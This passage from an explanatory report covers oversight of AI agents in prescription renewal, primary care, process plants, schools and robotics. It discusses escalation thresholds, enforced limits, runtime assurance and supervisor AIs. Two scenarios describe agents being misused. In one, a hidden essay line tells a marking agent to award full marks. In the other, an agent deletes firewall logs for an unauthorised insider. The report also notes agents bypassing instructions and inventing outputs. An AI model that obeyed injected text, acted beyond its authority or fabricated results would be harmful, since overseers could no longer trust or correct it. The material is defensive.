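| Case | *p* | *d* | *L* | *p* × *d* × *L* | *c* | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal, careful reviewer | 3% | 80% | $2,000 | $48 | $20 | Yes |
| Same renewal, hurried reviewer | 3% | 20% | $2,000 | $12 | $20 | No |
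| Blood thinner, hurried reviewer | 3% | 20% | $50,000 | $300 | $20 | Yes |
| Practice hint, teacher | 10% | 80% | $5 | $0.40 | $1 | No |
| Speed change on a line, operator | 2% | 50% | $10,000 | $100 | $15 | Yes |

Rearranging the rule gives the threshold *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*). For the ordinary renewal, a careful reviewer should see any case with more than a 1.25 per cent chance of error (20 divided by 1,600). With the hurried reviewer, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. More of the agent's errors should then go through unreviewed, even though the agent is no safer, because the hurried review prevents so little loss. This is a good reason to fix the review before loosening the limits on the agent.

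The blood thinner case shows that a clinic must decide who reviews a case as well as when to escalate it. Sending the case to the hurried reviewer gives an expected net gain of $280, but that reviewer misses 80 per cent of the errors. Suppose a pharmacist with the patient's full record would catch 90 per cent of them and cost $150. The pharmacist's review would prevent an expected loss of $1,350, for a net gain of $1,200. The formula can therefore help to choose the reviewer as well as the cases. If even the best reviewer leaves too much risk, the clinic should not give such cases to the agent.

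The rule also leaves out the chance that a reviewer will spoil a correct decision, as physicians' edits sometimes did in the AMIE study. The clinic should add that expected harm to *c*. Putting a dollar value on a stroke is uncomfortable, but any fixed threshold implies one. The rule treats cases one at a time, but a reviewer who gets too many will correct fewer errors in each.

### Doctronic's first five months

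*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, describes automatic escalation as one of the pilot's meaningful safeguards. Results from the first five months give some idea of how well escalation works. Physicians were still reviewing everything, so they judged both the renewals the AI recommended and the cases it handed over.

TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated 28 per cent, for reasons including complications and the need for new laboratory work. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a confirmatory test, and a second physician reviewed the case. Agreement rises to 97 per cent if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it, according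 to Fierce Healthcare. The table converts these percentages to cases per 100 requests.

| Per 100 requests | Cases | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for renewal, first reviewer | 72 | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Recommended for renewal, counting the second reviewer | 72 | 69.8 | 2.2 |
| Escalated to a physician | 28 | 19.3 | 8.7 |

The figure that matters for escalation is the share of cases needing a person that the AI caught, which the agreement rates don't measure directly. By the first reviewer's standard, 25.8 cases in every 100 needed a person. The AI rightly escalated 19.3 of these and would have renewed the other 6.5, so it caught about 75 per cent. By the more lenient standard, it missed only 2.2 cases in every 100 and caught about 90 per cent of those that needed a person (19.3 of 21.5).

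An agent that first reviewers agree with 91 per cent of the time may still miss a quarter of the cases it should hand to a person. If it had acted alone, first reviewers would have questioned about 90 of every 1,000 renewals it issued, and about 30 would have remained in question after a second opinion. The disagreements generally carried mild risk, so 30 questionable renewals would not mean 30 injured patients. Many concerned a missing test rather than a wrong drug. For missing tests, a fixed rule that requires the test on file would probably help more than a better confidence score.

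The 90 per cent figure is probably too high. The second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could remove an objection but not add one. If a second physician had also checked the 65.5 renewals that the first accepted, that physician might have objected to some of them.

Even the 75 per cent figure is uncertain. Physicians judged 69 per cent of clinical escalations appropriate, but the calculation applies that rate to all 28 escalations. If only half of the 28 were clinical, counting only those would lower the shares to about 60 and 82 per cent. The sample is also small. If there were 200 requests, for example, the 75 per cent would be based on about 52 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 62 to 85 per cent. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and saw only the information its AI had gathered.

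When the pilot became public in January, a state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's own data showed its AI matching human doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company may have measured agreement differently, but the lower figure from live use is a better basis for planning.

Physicians called the other 31 per cent of escalations, about 9 of every 100 requests, overly cautious. Utah's AI office wrote that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome", and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. This is reasonable while a physician reads every case, because an unnecessary escalation adds little work. Once physicians stop reading every case, each unnecessary escalation requires an extra review and makes a patient wait. The American College of Physicians wants evaluations to cover wrongly denied refills as well as wrongly approved ones.

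Doctronic could adjust the system to escalate less, but it would then miss some necessary escalations too. Suppose a new setting halved the unnecessary escalations and missed a tenth of the necessary ones. Physicians would receive about 22 cases per 100 instead of 28, and the share of cases caught would drop from 75 to 67 per cent by the first reviewer's standard. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on *L*, and therefore on which drugs the missed cases involve.

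### Too many alerts

Industrial control rooms had trouble with escalation long before language models existed. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, reported that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before an explosion in 1994. No one can judge an alarm every two or three seconds, so *d* was close to zero no matter how serious an alarm was.

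The usual limits on alarm rates now come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator, and about two in that time as the most a person can manage. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response, so a message that requires no action from the operator shouldn't be an alarm.

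These limits apply to the total number of interruptions a person receives from all machines. Suppose an operator already gets six alarms an hour and the plant adds ten agents, each of which escalates once an hour. Each agent's log shows only one escalation an hour, but the operator now has 16 interruptions an hour, above the manageable limit of 12. An hourly average also doesn't show whether interruptions arrive together. If one failed sensor feeds all ten agents, they may all escalate in the same minute.

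In schools, pupils bear much of the burden of false alarms. Monitoring software such as Gaggle scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence, and alerts staff. According to school district records reported by the Associated Press in August 2025, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

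One useful alert in three isn't obviously a bad rate. If even a few of those alerts led staff to a suicidal child, they justified the hours spent on false alarms. But the calculation also has to include a false alarm's effect on the pupil. In a Tennessee case from the same report, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that her school's software had flagged in an online chat, and she spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, so a teacher who knew her had little opportunity to judge the message first. The value of *c* is very different for escalation to a school counsellor and escalation to the police, so a school should set a separate threshold for each.

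### When software interrupts the clinician

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reverses the roles. The clinician does the work, and the software interrupts when it finds a likely mistake. The same rule applies, but *p* is now the chance that the clinician is wrong, *d* the chance that an alert leads to a correction, and *c* the burden of the interruption. A missed alert is less dangerous than a missed escalation because the patient still gets a clinician's ordinary care.

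The first version of Penda's tool, called AI Consult, gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how they pressed a button in the patient record and chose one of a few set prompts. They did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. A clinician who is confidently wrong sees no need for advice, so in January 2025 Penda made the tool run in the background.

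The new version runs whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as symptoms, diagnosis or medicines. It sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on the unfinished note and so another red alert, a loop that engineers had to fix. Missing vital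 signs continued to trigger red alerts, but missing details in the medical history triggered so many that Penda chose a more lenient threshold, even though the requests for those details were reasonable.

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, and compared visits with the tool to visits without it. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of visits that began with a red result fell from 45 to 35 per cent, which is still high.

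Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study. The raters judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better in those records than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, and chance could explain the difference.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the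 group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the other. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

Adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial found no clear benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but it can't rule out a smaller reduction. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans again scored better with the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

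A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4 per cent. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4 per cent.

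Some clinicians may have had good reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. But most of the alerts were sound, and every one had forced the clinician to stop and click. The frequency of alarms doesn't easily explain the response either. About a third of visits had red results, so at 11 minutes per visit a clinician would have reached one such visit roughly every half hour, though a single visit could produce several alerts. The trial added no incentive to act on the advice, whereas in the earlier study the effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. A clinic that plans to rely on escalation should therefore measure what people do after an alert, because escalation helps little if *d* is low, even when *p* is high and *L* is large.

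## Limits enforced outside the agent

Approval, sampling and escalation depend on a person noticing an error and acting on it, which people often fail to do. At Penda Health, clinicians did nothing about 23 per cent of the red alerts that the panel reviewed. A hospital or plant therefore also needs limits that still apply when nobody responds. An operating envelope is the range of actions, values and circumstances within which an agent may act. Engineers, pharmacists or teachers set it in advance, and something other than the AI model enforces it.

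### Instructions and limits

Written instructions alone are not enough to limit an agent. A clinic can tell its agent never to renew an opioid, and the model will usually comply. But the model processes that instruction along with everything else it reads, so it may misread the instruction, lose track of it or follow a later message that contradicts it, and then nothing stops the renewal. The clinic can prevent this by also giving the agent an account from which the prescribing system refuses every opioid order. The agent may still write the order, but the pharmacy never receives it.

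*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions, the standing text that a developer places above any user's request. It recommends constraints that an agent cannot override. The table gives illustrative examples.

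| Limit | Example | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | The agent can draft a prescription but not sign it | A bad draft that a doctor signs |
| List of allowed tools | A tutoring agent can send hints but has no email | A wrong hint |
| Value range | A controller rejects any speed above 300 bottles a minute | A permitted speed that is wrong for today's bottles |
| Rate limit | The pharmacy connection accepts 20 renewals an hour | The first 20 errors |
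| Separate equipment | A heat switch cuts the motor's power | Damage that produces no heat |

A rate limit restricts how much a faulty agent can do before staff notice. If the agent can send 600 renewals an hour and staff take three hours to notice, 1,800 patients get a renewal from it. A limit of 20 an hour reduces that number to 60.

Permissions fail to limit an agent properly when they are broader than its job requires. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to nearly everything. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over the logs.

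Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few access rights uses an agent that has many. It can also occur in schools, where a pupil might ask a tutoring agent for next week's test. If the agent works through the teacher's account, only its instructions keep it from revealing the test. An account limited to that pupil's exercises would prevent this because the agent could not open the test.

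Permissions also go out of date. An organisation may check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on that result for months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking permissions at every request and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends. They also say agents should be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions.

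An agent that is tightly limited in one area can be given more freedom in others. In Safin and Balta's example, an agent scans legislation unsupervised but cannot alter official records. Limits can also be too tight. An agent that may only read the patient's record and write a summary is fairly safe, but the clinic still has to process the renewals itself.

### The layers of a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries have long enforced limits in layers outside the controller. Suppose a vessel designed for 15 bar holds gas at about 8 bar. Gas flows in through one valve and out through another. The pressures in this example are invented.

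| Layer | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Normal range, up to 11 bar | Adjusts the outlet valve to hold the pressure steady |
| Alarm | 11.5 bar | Calls an operator, who finds the cause |
| Independent safety system | 13 bar | Shuts the inlet valve, whatever the controller is doing |
| Relief valve | 15 bar | Opens when the gas pushes harder than a spring |

An agent meant to save energy works in the first layer. If it makes a bad decision and the pressure climbs by 2 bar a minute, the operator has 45 seconds between the alarm and the shutdown. That is too little time to diagnose much, so the third layer acts automatically, and the last layer contains no software.

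Engineers call the third layer a safety instrumented system. In slides for an event, the professional automation society ISA (2024) divides each of the system's functions into three parts: a sensor, a "logic solver" that determines whether action is needed, and a final element such as a shutdown valve. In the example, the system has its own pressure sensor and valve. If the controller's sensor sticks at 9 bar when the actual pressure is 13 bar, the safety system still detects the correct pressure.

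Two international standards govern this equipment. IEC 61508 covers the design of electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers their use in the process industries. Under IEC 61511, a plant whose ordinary control system was not built to the safety standard must keep the safety system separate and independent enough that a controller failure cannot compromise it. Similarly, IEC 61508 requires engineers to treat the controller as part of the safety system, and hold it to the same requirements, if the two are not independent.

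This is why a plant can consider an AI controller that no one can fully verify. Its case for safety rests on the simpler equipment. But the controller still affects the risk, because it determines how often the safety system has to act. Let *D* be the number of times a year that the pressure reaches 13 bar, and *F* the chance that the safety system fails when it does. The yearly rate at which the pressure passes through that layer is roughly

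*D* × *F*

If the pressure reaches 13 bar once in ten years (*D* = 0.1) and the safety system fails one time in 100 (*F* = 0.01), the rate is 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. If an agent then runs the vessel closer to its limits to save steam, and the pressure reaches 13 bar once a year, the rate rises to once in 100 years, even though the safety system is as good as before. A plant that installs an agent should therefore count how often its safety system prevents an accident, because an increase is a warning even if no accident has happened.

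If the relief valve also fails one time in 100, the vessel would be expected to exceed its design pressure once in 10,000 years, even with the agent. This estimate multiplies the two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. A contractor who miscalibrates every instrument on the vessel can make two layers fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The IEC has added requirements on such failures to a new edition of the hardware part of IEC 61508, and voting on that edition closes on 13 November 2026.

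### AI and safety functions

Separation does not settle whether AI could ever form part of the safety system, and neither does any finished standard. A technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The layered vessel is an example of the second.

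A fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in draft. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three arrangements and adds detail on machine learning. The comment period for its third part, which contains worked applications, closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains how engineers use the draft. They first assign the AI one of six usage levels. At A1, the highest, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At D, the lowest, designers have separated the AI from the safety functions, so it has no part in them and cannot affect them. Liu and Liu's clinical scale runs the other way, with A1 meaning advice. Engineers then assign a technology class. They can develop and review class I systems fully with existing safety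 methods, class II only partly and class III not at all.

The system in that paper predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space and shows the prediction to operators. Its designers placed it at level D because a conventional emergency shutdown system works without it. This keeps the AI's errors from affecting the shutdown, but operators could still act on a wrong prediction. If the screen shows a room as clear and a technician walks in, the AI has influenced a safety decision even though it controls no valves. Advice has the same weakness here as in Durham's police stations. The plant would need a rule that nobody enters a room based on the prediction alone, and preferably a handheld gas detector.

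### Runtime assurance

An independent safety system acts late, and when it shuts the inlet valve, the plant stops producing. Runtime assurance is a method of catching a bad action before it reaches the equipment, so that the plant can keep running. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, for trying out new control software on a running system.

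For the vessel, it could work like this:

1. The agent proposes a setting for the outlet valve. It has no connection to the valve itself.
2. A separate checking program predicts the highest pressure that the setting could lead to.
3. If the prediction stays within the safe region, here up to 11 bar, the program passes the setting to the valve.
4. If the prediction goes above 11 bar, the program discards the setting and gives the valve to a simple controller that engineers have already proven. This one just opens the outlet fully.
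5. The agent gets the valve back when the pressure has stayed below 9 bar for ten minutes. Without such a rule, the two controllers could swap places every minute.

The prediction has to include the time a rescue would take. Suppose the program checks once a minute and the outlet valve needs half a minute to open. Let *P* be the pressure now and *r* the rise per minute that the setting would cause, and allow 0.3 bar for measurement error. The highest pressure before the simple controller could bring it down is then

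*P* + *r* + 0.5*r* + 0.3

| Pressure now | Rise per minute | Predicted peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 bar | 0.8 bar | 10.5 bar | Pass |
| 9.8 bar | 0.8 bar | 11.3 bar | Switch to the simple controller |
| 9.8 bar | 0.4 bar | 10.7 bar | Pass |

In the second row, a program that checked only the pressure one minute ahead would wrongly allow the setting. That pressure would be 10.6 bar, or 10.9 with the measurement error, which is still inside the safe region. The simple controller would take over at the next check, but the pressure would keep rising while the valve opened and could reach 11.3 bar. A state counts as safe only if the simple controller can still keep the process within bounds from there.

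The method depends on a correct prediction. If something blocks the outlet pipe, the prediction is wrong, and the simple controller cannot help because it acts through the same pipe. A stuck sensor would give both the agent and the checking program false readings. In either case the pressure rises until the independent safety system closes the inlet, so a plant that adopts runtime assurance still needs every other layer.

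Engineers also have to choose how wide to make the safe region. If the agent saves steam by running at 10.8 bar, a limit of 11 bar will interrupt it constantly, and managers will want to raise the limit. They might be right, but the decision should be made by the people responsible for the vessel rather than for the steam bill. They can use the log of discarded settings to see how often the agent proposed going outside the limit.

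Limits are harder to enforce on AI in cars than on a pressure vessel, where a monitor compares one number with one limit. The car safety standard ISO 26262 requires independent mechanisms to control the risks of a component, and *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes using a separate monitor to do this for AI that interprets a car's sensor data. No single number separates a correctly recognised pedestrian from a missed one, so the monitor has to detect when the AI's input is unlike its training data. Clinics have a similar problem, because few decisions about a patient depend on a single measurement.

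### Reinforcement learning in two plants

The best-known AI agents controlling a running plant use software from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a score which ones work. It is not a language model and doesn't take written instructions, so its record is not evidence about agents that take such instructions.

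The first test at scale was in Japan. In early 2022 the software ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days at a JSR chemical plant, according to the two companies. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business, adopted the software for regular use the following year.

The larger deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents there now directly control the removal of acid gases. The plant uses a liquid called amine to absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas, then heats the amine with steam to release them so that it can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas impure, while too much wastes energy. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes the unit as one of the most dynamic and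 energy-intensive parts of such a plant, which makes it an attractive target for this kind of control.

Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability before connecting them. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The agents work through the plant's Yokogawa control system, so the existing safety functions still apply. Operators can still intervene, and the company reports that they now do so much less often.

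In the initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, and the process was more stable although outdoor conditions varied. Yokogawa, which sells the system, and Aramco, its customer, published these figures while the detailed evaluation was still under way. They do not state how long they measured or what baseline they used. The savings are plausible because a controller that keeps a process steadier can run it with less excess amine and steam.

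Yokogawa doesn't report how often the plant's alarms and shutdowns were triggered before and after the change, or how often operators took over. Those figures would be more useful for judging safety. Less manual intervention could mean that the agents handle disturbances well, or that operators have stopped correcting small problems.

Nobody approves each valve adjustment, so the plant's existing safety functions must be the protective mechanism that Zheng and colleagues require for chemical processes.

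### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information.

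CISA and its partners state that humans remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice is hard to apply to an agent that adjusts valves all day, because the agent can't wait for consent each time and an operator who only watches may react too slowly.

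Where AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend that safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state trigger human intervention. They also want plants to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a threshold. This is close to runtime assurance, except that the fallback may be a person. A human fallback works only if operators can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode that skill.

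The guidance also describes a limit set by the agent's place in the network. Predictive models typically work close to the machinery, where they might detect a failing pump. Language models typically work on the business side, with data that the plant has exported. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data outwards and accepts no permanent connection back in. An agent on the business side can then read yesterday's vibration figures and draft a repair order, but neither the agent nor an attacker who takes it over has a route to the pump.

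The six agencies behind the 2026 guidance on agents go further in one respect, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks for now. Their guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it doesn't cover Yokogawa's controllers. But neither a prescription agent nor an agent that changes a refinery's settings would meet the agencies' standard. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. In August 2026, after an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in a notice that listed poorly enforced boundaries among the causes of unexpected actions by agents.

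### Robot cells

Robots need the same separation on a much shorter timescale. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, covers the machines and the cells they work in. A cell may have a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened. In an open cell, a scanner can slow or stop the robot as a person comes near, or the robot's own safety controls can limit its force. Even if an AI model plans the robot's path, the safety-rated equipment controls whether the arm can move and how fast.

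A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre a second. If the scanner and brakes need half a second to stop the arm, the gap between them shrinks by 1.3 metres in that time. If the cell relied instead on a model that took three seconds to recognise the person, it would need a gap of nearly 8 metres, more than most factories can spare.

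### Clinics and schools

Clinics mostly limit which actions an agent can take. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, report that many medical agents can take only predefined actions and need explicit approval for high-impact ones. They outline an agent that monitors patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests. The agent watches for trends and alerts staff, but a person must approve any dose change.

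A hospital can enforce limits on an agent through roles in its record system. The agent's account can read test results and file draft orders, but only a prescriber's account can sign them. A restricted drug list, such as Utah's, works similarly if the software that sends prescriptions checks it. If the list exists only in the text given to the model, it is an instruction, which the model might not follow.

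These limits are cruder than a pressure limit. A permitted drug can still be wrong for a patient, and a dose within the usual range can still be dangerous. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and patients have died after taking it every day by mistake. A check on the size of each dose would accept 15 milligrams whether the order was weekly or daily. To catch the mistake, someone has to think in advance to make the check cover the drug, dose and frequency together.

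The infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, is probably the closest thing a hospital has to a plant's independent safety system. Many pumps store a library of drugs with hard rate limits and will not run above them, whatever rate the ordering software sends. Most prescriptions involve no such device. They also have no safe default, so a clinic that blocks an agent's action needs to arrange what the patient gets instead.

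Schools can use simpler limits. An agent that gives feedback rarely needs more than read-only access to the learning platform and a place to save drafts. Suppose a pupil adds a line in white text to the end of an essay, telling the marking agent to award full marks. This is prompt injection, and a model may follow the line even if it has been instructed not to. If the agent can open only one essay at a time and write only a draft mark for that pupil, the injection can change at most one mark, which the teacher can still correct. With write access to the whole gradebook, the agent could be made to change other pupils' marks too.

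Read-only access also has risks. An agent that can read every pupil's record and send messages can reveal one child's special needs to another child's parents. The school should therefore restrict what the agent reads as well as what it writes.

An agent permitted to give students hints can still give wrong ones. In schools, and to a large extent in clinics, enforced limits rule out some of the worst outcomes, but whoever checks the work still has to catch ordinary mistakes of judgement.

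### A second AI as supervisor

Since people can't read everything and fixed limits don't measure quality, some developers want a second AI to check the first. The most ambitious attempt is ADVOCATE, a programme of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. The programme launched on 13 January 2026 (American Hospital Association, 2026) and aims to build an agent for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H wants the agent to write and change prescriptions, support diagnoses and recommend when a human should step in.

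ARPA-H has since chosen the teams and committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each develop a clinical agent and must submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines and devices regulator, within 24 months of the contract. Stanford University will build the supervisor, which is meant to detect unsafe recommendations and unfamiliar situations in real time once the clinical agents are in use.

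According to ARPA-H, Stanford's supervisor will work in three stages that use progressively more computing power:

1. A filter picks out unusual cases.
2. Fixed rules screen for known problems.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, which people can inspect.

This order saves money because the costly stage doesn't have to run on everything. But if only flagged cases move on, the auditor never examines an error that looks ordinary. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, considers the supervisor the harder of the two systems to build. The supervisor is supposed to work for any disease, so that hospitals can use it beyond cardiology, and therefore can't rely on limits specific to the heart.

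Updoc, one of the clinical agents, has a more conventional safeguard, in which the part that talks to patients has no authority to act. Clinicians write a set of rules, and software checks every proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out. This is a limit in the strict sense. If the model proposes doubling a dose and the protocol allows an increase of only a quarter, the dose doesn't double. Stanford's supervisor, as ARPA-H describes it, monitors agents and detects problems, which is closer to observation. Whether the supervisor can also stop an action in time will matter a great deal.

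The main objection to using a second AI as a supervisor is that it may fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose a clinical agent makes 200 unsafe recommendations, and the supervisor caught 90 per cent of planted errors in tests. If it does as well on the agent's own errors, it misses 20. But both systems may have learned from similar text and share the same gaps. If the supervisor catches only 40 per cent of the agent's own errors, it misses 120, and the tests with planted errors would not have revealed the problem.

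The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe one way this could happen in another of their scenarios, where an agent under strain invents an output and the agents downstream accept it as true. The directorate and its partners still recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they would also require a human's approval.

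Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the supervisor its own source of information, as process plants do with their safety systems. The safety system on the vessel is useful more because it has its own sensor than because its logic is clever. Suppose a patient with heart failure takes ibuprofen for a sore knee and doesn't mention it to the clinical agent. Ibuprofen can make the body retain fluid, but the agent finds nothing wrong in the conversation. A supervisor that reads the same conversation will probably miss the problem too, even if a different company trained it. A supervisor that also receives the patient's weight from a bathroom scale each morning could detect the fluid within days, and a fixed rule about weight gain might do this as well as a language model.

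As with escalation, extra sensitivity produces more false alarms. If the supervisor in the example catches 180 of the 200 unsafe recommendations but also flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 sound ones, 490 of its 670 flags are false.

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the systems independently. Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, plans to run the agents in "shadow mode", in which they make recommendations that nobody acts on, before testing them in randomised trials. Shadow mode would be a good time to measure the overlap. Clinicians could collect the agents' actual errors and check how many the supervisor had caught, before any patient depended on the supervisor.

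## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Fixed limits cannot stop an agent from choosing the wrong drug at a permitted dose, so most workflows still depend on a person to notice the mistake. The argument that a human check makes them safe has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees the information that would reveal an error.
2. The reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one.
3. The reviewer has the time to check and the authority to stop the action.
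4. The reviewer acts on what they conclude.

A reviewer will fail to stop an error if any of these four premises is false in that case. If each premise held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about 66 per cent of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers mostly work from material the agent has gathered, as Doctronic's physicians did, so they miss whatever the patient left out. A transcript also omits how the patient looked and sounded. David Liebovitz, a physician at Northwestern Medicine, says in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* that AI still cannot pick up some cues from tone and body language. A physician who later reads the AI's notes cannot recover those cues.

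Reviewers may not look at information even when it is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Omissions are probably harder for a reviewer to catch. If a draft recommends the wrong antibiotic, the physician can see the name and disagree, but if a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing.

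Eye-tracking suggests one way reviewers can miss errors. Some hospitals use software that marks suspected polyps (growths in the bowel) on live colonoscopy video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the video when such software was running. Looking less widely saves effort and does no harm as long as the software marks everything that matters.

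### Telling a wrong answer from a right one

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers, and still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

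A hospital would not keep using a product that was wrong 12 times in 40, so these figures do not predict what happens in practice. Rarer errors might do less damage overall, but a reader who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row may also check the next one less carefully. Experience also helped in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which 20 residents assessed written breast-imaging cases. The more advanced residents were much less susceptible to automation bias, though the small sample makes the size of the difference uncertain.

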